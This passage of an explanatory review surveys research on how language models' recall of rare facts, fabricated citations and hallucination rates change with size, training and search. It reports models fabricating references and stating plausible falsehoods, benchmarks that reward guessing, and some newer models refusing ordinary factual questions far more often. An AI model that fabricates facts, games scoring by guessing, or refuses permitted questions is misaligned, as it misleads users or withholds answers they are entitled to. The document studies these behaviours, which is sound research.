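The formula also cannot show whether some topics are too rare for scale to help, because a larger P always raises its result, even for the rarest topic. At the far end of the curve, where quality is close to zero, ten times the parameters multiply it by about 4.4, so a model could get several times better on a very rare topic and still fail almost every time. Only a test with many topics as rare as rural school dropout could distinguish this from no improvement.

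### Less-cited papers

Citation counts are a separate measure of rarity, since a model probably sees a paper's details more often if more reference lists include it. Smith and colleagues looked up the citation counts of the references that models got right. The median was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 806 for the version with 405 billion, and 589 for a further-trained variant of the same size. Across ten models, each tenfold increase in size cut the median by a little more than half.

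The true drop may be larger. About a tenth of the references had no confident match in OpenAlex, and those were disproportionately obscure.

Citation counts predict accuracy in other tests too. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of computer science papers almost word for word when the papers had more than about 1,000 citations. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the transition from made-up to memorized details starts at about 90 citations and ends at 1,248. Neither result shows how the transition changes with model size, but the Llama medians suggest that it moves toward less-cited papers as models get larger.

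A separate audit supports the effect of size. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations from ten models. Llama 4 Maverick fabricated 33.5% of its citations, compared with 49.4% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Both activate 17 billion parameters per token, but Maverick has 400 billion in total and Scout has 109 billion. Smith and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models fit the general trend when measured by total parameters. Remembering facts seems to depend on how much a model can store in all its parameters, including those it does not use for a given token.

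GPT-5 mini also fabricated a smaller share of its citations than the smaller GPT-5 nano, 11.4% against 23.3%. Being newer helped less reliably than being larger. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 fabricated 56.8% of its citations, while the older Haiku 3.5 fabricated 48.8%.

These percentages overstate how often the models invented papers outright. More than half of the citations Naser counted as fabricated probably referred to real papers but narrowly missed the matching threshold. With a looser threshold, the rates fall to 11.8% for Maverick and 18.0% for Scout, and the order within each pair stays the same.

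### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the rarest topic

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest of the 38 models tested, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention, a rare topic. The formula, extended to 1.6 trillion parameters, predicts 0.91 and 0.56, which is close for climate change but 0.13 too high for dropout prevention.

Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding explains only a small part of the difference. Either size is more than ten times that of Kimi K3 and at least 80 times that of the largest model used in the fit. Both estimates assume that only size changes, the same assumption that made the BLOOM estimate so large.

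The score of 0.43 is weak evidence about the tail. It is based on ten references, and OpenAlex lists 32 works on the subject, so a perfect score would require the model to recall almost a third of those works, or relevant papers that the index search missed. A real paper about school dropout in cities might also count as only partly relevant, so the low score could come from real but less relevant papers as well as from invented ones.

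Across all 24 topics, V4 Pro's quality had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with the number of works, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median model's correlation was 0.55. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since V4 Pro gets nearly everything right on most topics. If so, most topics on the list are no longer rare enough to cause it many errors. Most of the errors that smaller models made on those topics are gone, so failures have shrunk on this set of inputs, though V4 Pro still does much worse on at least one topic.

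### Is there an upper limit?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scaling* that there is a limit to the facts a model can retain from training on text, however large the model is. They tested 24 models, from 14 million to 176 billion parameters, on 12,671 facts. Each question was an unfinished sentence, such as "The headquarters of Csepel SC is in". They used 20 wordings for each type of fact and counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected name.

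They also proposed a way to predict accuracy from the training text, called size-dependent mutual information. If P(s) is the share of documents that mention the subject, P(o) the share that mention the answer, and P(s, o) the share that mention both, the first step is:

I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log[P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

The fraction compares how often the two names appear together with how often they would do so by chance. Jiang and colleagues take the logarithm of I and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which gives a value they call MI. They then add the number of parameters, Φ:

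SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ)

The first step captures how strongly a subject is associated with the answer, which a plain document count misses. Paris and Europe appear together in 3.8 million passages, but the models completed "Paris is located in" with "Europe" only 4% of the time, presumably because France is the more natural answer. Csepel SC, a sports club, appears with Budapest in only 172 passages, but those are a large share of all passages about the club, and accuracy was 66%. Among the rarest fifth of the facts, document counts explained only 5% of the variation in accuracy for one 12-billion-parameter model, while SMI explained 76%. A rare fact may be fairly easy if its subject nearly always appears with the answer, although a model can also guess some of these answers from the subject's name.

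The formula's size term is much weaker. For a fact with an MI of 0.5, SMI is 0.488 for a 560-million-parameter model and 0.491 for a 176-billion-parameter one. But size made a considerable difference in the actual results. The smallest BLOOM model scored below 20% on 89% of the facts, while the largest did so on 66%.

Jiang and colleagues also measured the fit separately for each model. Since size is constant within a model, those fits cannot show whether the size term is right. Adding the size term increased the explained variation by only about 0.3 percentage points. They chose the term to make SMI level off as models grow, so the levelling off is an assumption of the formula.

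They give two reasons to expect an upper limit on accuracy. When SMI is at its maximum of 1, accuracy is only 53% for the largest BLOOM model and 58% to 63% for three models with 12 to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy also rises more slowly at the largest sizes and is still below 20% at 176 billion parameters.

The test itself may account for much of this. Some of the 20 wordings are odd, such as "cradle was in" for a birthplace, and Jiang and colleagues say that such wordings are harder for models. Even for a model that remembered every fact, "Europe" would not be the obvious end of the sentence about Paris. The apparent slowdown also depends heavily on one model, the largest BLOOM, which was trained on different text from the 12- and 20-billion-parameter models it is compared with.

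Their data do support diminishing returns in the ordinary sense. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of size, each extra billion parameters adds less than the one before, but still helps. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether their trends hold for the largest current models. The DeepSeek pair suggests that any point where growth stops helping lies further out, since scores on two tests of memory rose by 25 points or more between 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters.

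### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

All these tests count a wrong answer as a missing fact, but a model may have stored the fact and still fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. If it usually completed the passage correctly, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked about the same fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played its first show, and which band played its first show at that club.

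By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. The gap in recall was much wider. Without reasoning step by step before answering, the model could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from popular pages and 63.3% of those from unpopular ones. Reasoning added 11 points on the popular pages and 20 on the unpopular ones.

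Model size mostly affected how many facts a model stored. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. A growing share of the remaining errors concerned facts the model had stored. Some facts that seem too rare for a model to learn may therefore be ones it has learned but cannot easily recall. Better training or more reasoning could fix those errors without more parameters.

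Reasoning does not always help with references. In the test by Smith and colleagues, it raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 0.05 to 0.11 but lowered the scores of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions by 0.05 and 0.07. The passages that Calderon and colleagues supplied may have helped models infer some answers. A high storage rate for little-read Wikipedia pages may also not extend to a paper with a dozen citations, because even those pages cover subjects that someone thought worth an article.

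## Obscure facts in seven grades of difficulty

The tests of scholarly references let each model choose which papers to name. Li, whose comparison of model size and release date came up earlier, instead gave every model the same 1,400 factual questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. He tested 201 models, but the main results come from 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Because the questions are fixed, error rates in each tier can be compared across model sizes, which is nearly enough to tell whether failures shrink with scale or move to rarer inputs.

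### Facts that a model has to store

A model can add two numbers it has never seen together because one rule covers every sum, but no rule gives the year in which the State Polytechnic of Indramayu opened (2014). A model can only narrow the year down. Picking one year from the roughly 500 between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits of information, since 2⁹ is 512. Li calls such facts incompressible, because better reasoning cannot supply the missing bits.

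If each parameter holds a limited number of bits, the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2025) measured this limit with biographies of invented people. They generated the facts at random, so they could calculate the fewest bits a model needed to reproduce them as accurately as it did. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

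*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. The researchers measured how much a trained model helped compress the strings, and added more strings until the total compression stopped rising. The maximum was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the setup, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small models that memorized random labels.

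By any of these figures, the largest models should have plenty of room. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold after enough training. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and could hold more than 100 times as much at 2 bits per parameter. Yet it scored only 21% on the sixth tier, where most questions come from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia.

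The training text probably explains much of this gap. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with useless text, using seven useless tokens for every biography token. Models that saw each fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they had without the useless text. With 1,000 exposures in the same mixture, they stored only 1.3 times less than that baseline. Useless text therefore does the most damage to rare facts, much as web text crowded out the rarer biographies in the experiments by Gu and colleagues. Putting a special marker in front of every useful passage cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold, without adding parameters.

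### How the questions got their tiers

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of its candidate questions fell into the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li requested. Most of the harder questions therefore come from Wikidata (557) or from records of computer science researchers (345). The remaining 97 were mostly written by hand.

Six reference models then decided where each question went. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's reference model answered it and the next weaker one did not:

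| Tier | Reference model that answers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine |
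| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

To earn full marks on a question about a researcher, a model had to name the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. The subfield alone earned half marks. Wrong answers and refusals both scored zero, so a model that often declines to answer can look less knowledgeable than it is.

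The tiers measure difficulty for these six models, but they also track rarity. The median researcher has 6,859 citations in the third tier and 325 in the seventh. Across 140 models, the average score was 7% on researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% on those with at least 10,000. In a sample of 78 Wikidata questions, the correlation between the subject's Wikipedia page views and the share of models that answered correctly was 0.77.

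Facts about a famous subject can still be rare. Among subjects with Wikipedia pages in at least 16 languages, models got 73% on questions asking for a name but 47% on questions asking for a founding year. Li points out that thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge while very few give the year it opened. How often text states a fact seems to matter more than how well known its subject is.

### Where each tier crosses one half

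A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. With N as the number of parameters in billions, the main fit is:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds 15.9 percentage points. The formula gives 39% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 70% for one with 800 billion. Size explains 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91) among the 93 models from 19 developers. That figure is somewhat inflated because Li left out models that refused too often or had lost recall in post-training. Among 100 models he used for another test, size explained 81%.

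The straight line is an average of seven quite different trends. Li describes each tier with an S-shaped curve:

tier score = L / (1 + e^(−k(log N − m)))

Here L is the level at which the curve flattens out, k is its steepness, and m is its midpoint, the logarithm of the model size at which the score reaches half of L. Every tier has its own values. The scores of individual models show roughly where the midpoints lie:

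| Model | Parameters | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 87% | 60% | 13% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 97% | 96% | 51% | 26% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 99% | 99% | 81% | 57% | 22% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 billion | 99% | 99% | 90% | 80% | 51% | 21% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 100% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 84% | 46% | 18% |
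| **Points gained per tenfold size, 93 models** | | 7.2 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 2.2 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gets about half of the third tier right. The 70-billion-parameter model gets more than half of the fourth tier right, and Maverick just reaches half on the fifth. The tail boundary moves outward as models grow. Between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the score on the third tier rose by 38 points, while none of the last three tiers gained more than 3. Most of the improvement came from questions just past the smaller model's boundary, as the moving-boundary reading predicts.

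The same table shows errors shrinking on a fixed set of questions. On the third tier, the failure rate falls from 87% for the smallest model to 3% for the largest. Size only partly explains the last step, because the largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was reasoning step by step. Without that reasoning, it scored only 16% on the sixth tier.

Some of this pattern follows from the sorting. A question is in the fourth tier because a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered it and one with 32 billion did not, so the boundary had to move between those two models. Much of the 15.9-point slope also comes from the design. Under the sorting rule, the smallest reference model answers one tier out of seven and Kimi K2.5 answers five, a rise of 57 points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points for every tenfold increase. Reference models spaced further apart would have given a gentler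 slope.

The Llama results suggest that other developers' models follow the same order, which the sorting did not guarantee. If a Qwen model cannot recall a fact, other models of about its size tend not to recall it either. This is good evidence that the boundary is similar across families, though how fast it moves depends on how the questions were chosen.

### The two hardest tiers

The strongest models in the test have moved well into the sixth tier:

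| Model | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 72% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 17% |

Gemini 3 models scored 94% on the sixth tier and 28% on the seventh, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was used to help choose what went into both tiers, so Li leaves that family out of his main comparison. The developers of these closed models do not publish their sizes, so we cannot tell from the scores how much of the lead comes from parameter count.

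The seventh tier looks like a region where every model fails, but it exists by construction. A question got in only if all six reference models missed it. With a stronger reference model at the top, some of those questions would have gone into a lower tier. This tier therefore can't show that some facts will stay out of reach however large models become, and Li doesn't claim that it does. (Selection of this kind affects other tests too.)

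Low scores on this tier are also hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11%, although the sorting rule should have limited the tier to questions it had missed. SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, scored 18%, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Guessing probably explains much of this, since half the tier's questions are about researchers and a lucky guess at a subfield earns half marks. Li says that guesses account for part of the scores and that nine of the questions are too easy for the tier. A gain of a few points here is therefore weak evidence that larger models have started to learn the rarest facts.

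Some failures on this tier came from errors in the official answers. When Li corrected the official answers to five questions, all five moved from the seventh tier to the fifth, because model answers he had marked wrong were right.

The scoring has also changed. In the April 2026 version, models lost a point for each wrong answer, and every model appeared to score close to zero on the seventh tier. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the original paper's description. Li later dropped the penalty, and the typical score on the seventh tier rose to about 8%.

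Li had built the test mainly to estimate the sizes of closed models, and the correction changed those estimates most. Sturgeon and Chan estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, compared with 9.7 trillion in the original paper. In reply, Li said he had produced the paper and code with AI agents in about four days, without review, and that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. The trend among open models is better supported, because their sizes are public and the fit stays close under several scoring methods.

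### What newer training has and has not improved

Capability per parameter on reasoning tests has doubled about every three and a half months. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this as "capability density", a model's effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score.

Among the 100 open models in this comparison, doubling the parameters added about 4.5 points. Li calculated that if three and a half months of progress were worth a doubling, models of a fixed size would gain 1.29 points a month on his questions. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, which rules out the predicted rate.

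Reasoning has improved much faster than factual recall. At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. The monthly gain was 0.82 points on MMLU-Pro, which mixes knowledge and reasoning, and 0.03 on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, though the SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models. Developers reported these scores themselves, and well-known tests tend to leak into training data, so part of the GPQA gain may not come from better reasoning.

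Sturgeon and Chan tested whether the recall result was robust by accounting for differences between developers and between model families, removing the open reference models, and changing the scoring. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every test. They also note that the Densing Law was never meant to cover the recall of facts, so Li has found a limit to the law rather than refuted it.

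A small improvement is still possible. When Li left out the six models with fewer than a billion parameters, the estimate rose to 0.20 points a month, which just missed statistical significance. Over the 33 months the models span, that would add up to about 6 points, less than half the gain from ten times as many parameters. Some models also do far better than expected for their size. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 75%, which the main fit predicts for a model with 1.5 trillion.

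### Why unused parameters still count

In the tests of scholarly references, mixture-of-experts models' recall tracked their total parameter count. This is probably because different tokens go to different experts, so a fact stored in an expert that is idle for most questions is still available when a question activates that expert.

Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. The difference is less decisive than it looks because, as Sturgeon and Chan point out, most of the active counts fall between 10 and 40 billion, and such a narrow range makes any trend harder to see. When they estimated model size from scores, their estimates of active parameters were only about 13% worse than their estimates of total parameters.

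Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained 32-expert mixture-of-experts models that used 8.8% of their parameters for each token. The models' capacity to store facts fell by a factor of 1.3, far less than the roughly 11-fold drop expected if only active parameters stored facts.

The two Llama 4 models, which have the same number of active parameters but different totals, also fit this pattern. Maverick, the larger, scored 64% on the seven tiers, and Scout scored 49%. A developer can therefore extend a model's knowledge to rarer facts by adding experts, with little increase in the compute needed per token.

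### Questions that the test threw out

Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, who often shared a name with someone else. Li then ran his own check, removed 89 questions, and rescored all the models on the remaining 1,311. The R² of the fit rose from 0.90 to 0.91, so the bad questions had added noise but had not created the trend. The hard tiers still cover a narrow range of subjects, since 43% of the questions in the last three tiers are about computer science researchers.

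An earlier filter matters more for the possibility of a new tail. While sorting the questions, Li dropped any that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the candidates. He attributes these reversals mainly to ambiguous wording, questions with several correct answers, and grading errors. Those causes surely explain some of them. For example, if asked when "Putnam" was founded, one model might give the date for the town in Connecticut and another the date for a county in Florida.

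But the filter removes every reversal among the reference models, whatever its cause. Suppose a larger model had learned about a famous person and began to confuse an obscure namesake with them, while a smaller model still answered correctly. Greater capability would have caused that failure, but the filter would have kept the question out of the final test. The seven tiers can therefore show old failures disappearing as models grow, but not whether new ones replace them.

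## Guessing, declining and looking up rare facts

Li's test gives no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". That makes sense for measuring memory, but the two affect users very differently. Someone who gets an invented founding year may rely on it, while someone who gets "I don't know" can look up the year elsewhere. The failure rate on rare facts therefore depends on whether failure means not knowing the answer or stating something false.

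### Two models that know the same facts

Suppose two small models know the same 60 facts out of 100. On the other 40, the first always declines to answer, while the second always guesses and is right one time in ten. A larger model knows 80 of the facts and guesses on the other 20, also getting one in ten right.

| | Small model, declines | Small model, guesses | Larger model, guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
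| Right | 60 | 64 | 82 |
| Wrong | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| Declined | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Failures, if only a right answer will do** | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| **Failures, if only false statements count** | 0 | 36 | 18 |

The small model that guesses is slightly better than the one that declines by the first count, but far worse by the second. If a developer replaced the small model that declines with the larger one, the first count would fall from 40 to 18, but false statements would rise from 0 to 18. These would look like a new tail, since the small model made no false statements on those 18 questions, but they would come from guessing rather than from the extra size.

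Real models differ in the same way. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of people, places and other subjects, found that Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama gave false descriptions of 30.0% and Gemma of 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. But GPT-5 mini declined about half the questions, which makes it much less useful.

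### Facts that appear once in training

Researchers call a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact a hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue that some hallucinations follow from the way models first learn, even if the training text contains no errors. The argument concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training. It has four main premises:

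- The training documents are independent samples from one source, and each states at most one fact.
- The facts are arbitrary, like what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, so no rule lets a model work out a fact it has not seen.
- There are far more plausible false statements than true ones.
- The model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur.

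The next step uses Alan Turing's estimate that, in a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is close to the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the training examples state a fact that appears nowhere else, about 20% of future examples will state facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to assign about 20% probability to statements it wasn't trained on. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all are false, so about 20% of its output will be false.

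Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact that appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Suppose there are a billion training examples about birthdays and s is 20%. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, and a perfectly calibrated base model must get at least about 19% wrong. With only a million examples, the third term subtracts nearly 12 points and the minimum drops below 8%.

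The formula does not include the number of parameters, so making a model larger without adding text does not change the floor. More text lowers it. The floor is close to the error rate of Hutter's memorizing learner and falls at the same rate, so ten times as much text would cut it by 37% in the first worked example. About 80% of the distinct facts would still appear only once, but they would make up a smaller share of the examples as the amount of text grew.

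This floor does not apply to facts that appear several times. Kalai and Vempala give scholarly references as an example, because even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. The invented references in the tests by Smith and colleagues and by Naser therefore need another explanation, such as limited capacity.

The theorem applies only to calibrated models, and Kalai and colleagues point out that nobody has to use a calibrated base model. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated. Post-training also moves models away from calibration. OpenAI's measurements showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The theorem helps explain why models start out guessing, but it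 sets no minimum hallucination rate for the chatbots that people use.

*Innovation* (2026) raises a narrower objection, which is that the original framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something true that is not in Wikipedia. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the analyst decide which statements count as errors.

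### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages this. If a right answer gets one point and everything else gets zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" gets none. Guessing is therefore the better choice however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten widely used tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

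They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. The 10% guess would lose eight points on average, and answering would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% sure. They want developers to add such rules to the main tests, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

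### Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, that already penalizes wrong answers. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, software and other fields. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. Models answer without search and are told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

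If c answers are correct, p partly correct, i incorrect, and the model declines a questions, the two main measures are:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Both guessing models in the worked example have a rate of 100%, although the larger one makes half as many false statements. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it did not get right.

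Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with public parameter counts, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano had a better net score than many models of its size or larger. A larger model with an unchanged hallucination rate still states fewer falsehoods, because it can answer more questions correctly and so guesses less often.

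The same thing can happen from one release to the next. The table below combines the paper's results with later figures from Artificial Analysis, from spring 2026 and from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version. The shares of wrong answers, Carbon's share of right answers, and the hallucination rates of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1 were calculated from the published rates and scores.

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
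|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% |

GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers, because it got more questions right. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the October version, which Artificial Analysis made harder by removing questions that had become too easy. Carbon got fewer answers right than Fable 5.1 but had the highest net score, 54 to Fable 5.1's 46, because it gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. The related Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

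A model can have a low hallucination rate because it answers fewer questions, even if it can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Haiku gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, but also fewer than half as many right ones. Excluding partly correct answers, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's, so the difference was mostly that Haiku answered less often. Only about 7% of Carbon's answers were wrong, which is an improvement in the accuracy of the answers given, though Carbon was tested on a different set of questions.

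AA-Omniscience does not sort its questions by how rare each fact is, so it can't show whether models guess more as facts become rarer. Li's three hardest tiers give some idea of how models behave on rare facts. When GPT-4.1 and its mini version didn't answer correctly in these tiers, they gave a wrong answer instead of refusing 98% to 99% of the time, but GPT-5 mini and nano did so only 3% to 4% of the time. The rate was 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. Differences this large between models from one developer suggest that training has a large effect on whether a model guesses.

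The rate of wrong answers also depends on the kind of question. Models gave wrong answers to between 37% and 47% of Li's questions about founding years but to fewer than 1% of those about capitals. Many four-digit numbers are plausible founding years, so a model that has not learned the answer can easily produce a plausible one.

### When later models decline more

On Li's test, without step-by-step reasoning, the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose from 51.1% for Opus 4 to 73.5% for Opus 4.6, then fell to 67.6% and 61.9% for the next two versions. Those two versions refused to answer far more often, which lowers the score. When Li applied a mild penalty for wrong answers, the ranking largely reversed.

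The effect can be large, as in an earlier pair of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%.

Li thinks these declines come more from refusals than from lost knowledge, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the fact. He also measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, which often happens when they are built on the same underlying network. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did so on eight of the nine questions they both missed. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so on none of the 15 they both missed, which suggests that Anthropic trained 4.7 separately. If so, 4.7 may never have learned some of the facts that 4.6 knew.

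A plot of Li's scores by release date could therefore suggest that newer Opus models fail more on rare facts, though a plot of false statements alone might show that they fail less.

### Recalling stored facts by reasoning

Models give some wrong answers and refusals because they fail to recall facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues found this with facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models in their study had stored nearly all the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts tested. With reasoning, that share fell to 11% or 12%.

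One cause of failed recall was the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, but 74% when the question reversed that order. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognize answers that they could not produce.

Two results suggest that reasoning does more than give a model extra chances to guess. When models reasoned, they got the same question right more often across repeated attempts. In models designed to reason, reasoning also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

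Some of the gap arises because the standard was stricter for recall than for storage. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but it counted as recalled only if the model answered each of four recall questions correctly more than half the time.

Li's results suggest that reasoning helps less with rarer facts. He compared 30 models with and without reasoning, and the benefit was largest on the third and fourth tiers and disappeared on the seventh. Reasoning raised the score by 2.3 points on average and helped 18 of the 30 models. The effect ranged from a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many of the losses seem to come from models refusing to answer more often when they reasoned.

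This fits Calderon and colleagues' findings. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but models have probably not stored most of the facts in Li's seventh tier. Reasoning also takes more computation, and a model has to detect when reasoning is needed.

### How far search closes the gap

A model may need to see a fact hundreds of times in training to store it reliably, but a search needs to find only one good page. Search should therefore help most with rare facts, much as the right Wikipedia text did for the people Kandpal and colleagues tested.

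*HalluHard* (2026) measured the effect of web search on conversations of several turns about law, medicine, research and coding, using 950 opening questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in just over 30% with it. The model was the same in both conditions, so the difference does not come from size or training.

Models made errors more often in later turns because they built on their earlier mistakes. Models with search still made claims that their sources did not support. Reasoning reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning did not always reduce them further.

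Newer models are also better at using search. On Google DeepMind's FACTS tests (Google DeepMind, 2025), Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could search and 35% fewer when it had to answer from memory. The questions in the two tests differ, so this is only rough evidence that models' use of search is improving faster than their memory.

A model's own knowledge still matters when it can search. Jackson and colleagues note that a model may misunderstand a specialist acronym and then search for the wrong thing. A model that is confident in a wrong answer may not search at all, so guessing can cause errors even when a search would find the answer. Kalai and colleagues say in a summary of their 2025 paper that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

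Ambiguous names are another problem. In *LongTailQA*, Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) checked three popular tests, including Mallen and colleagues' PopQA, and found that between 8% and 30% of the questions about rare subjects used a name that, like Putnam, belongs to more than one person, place or work.

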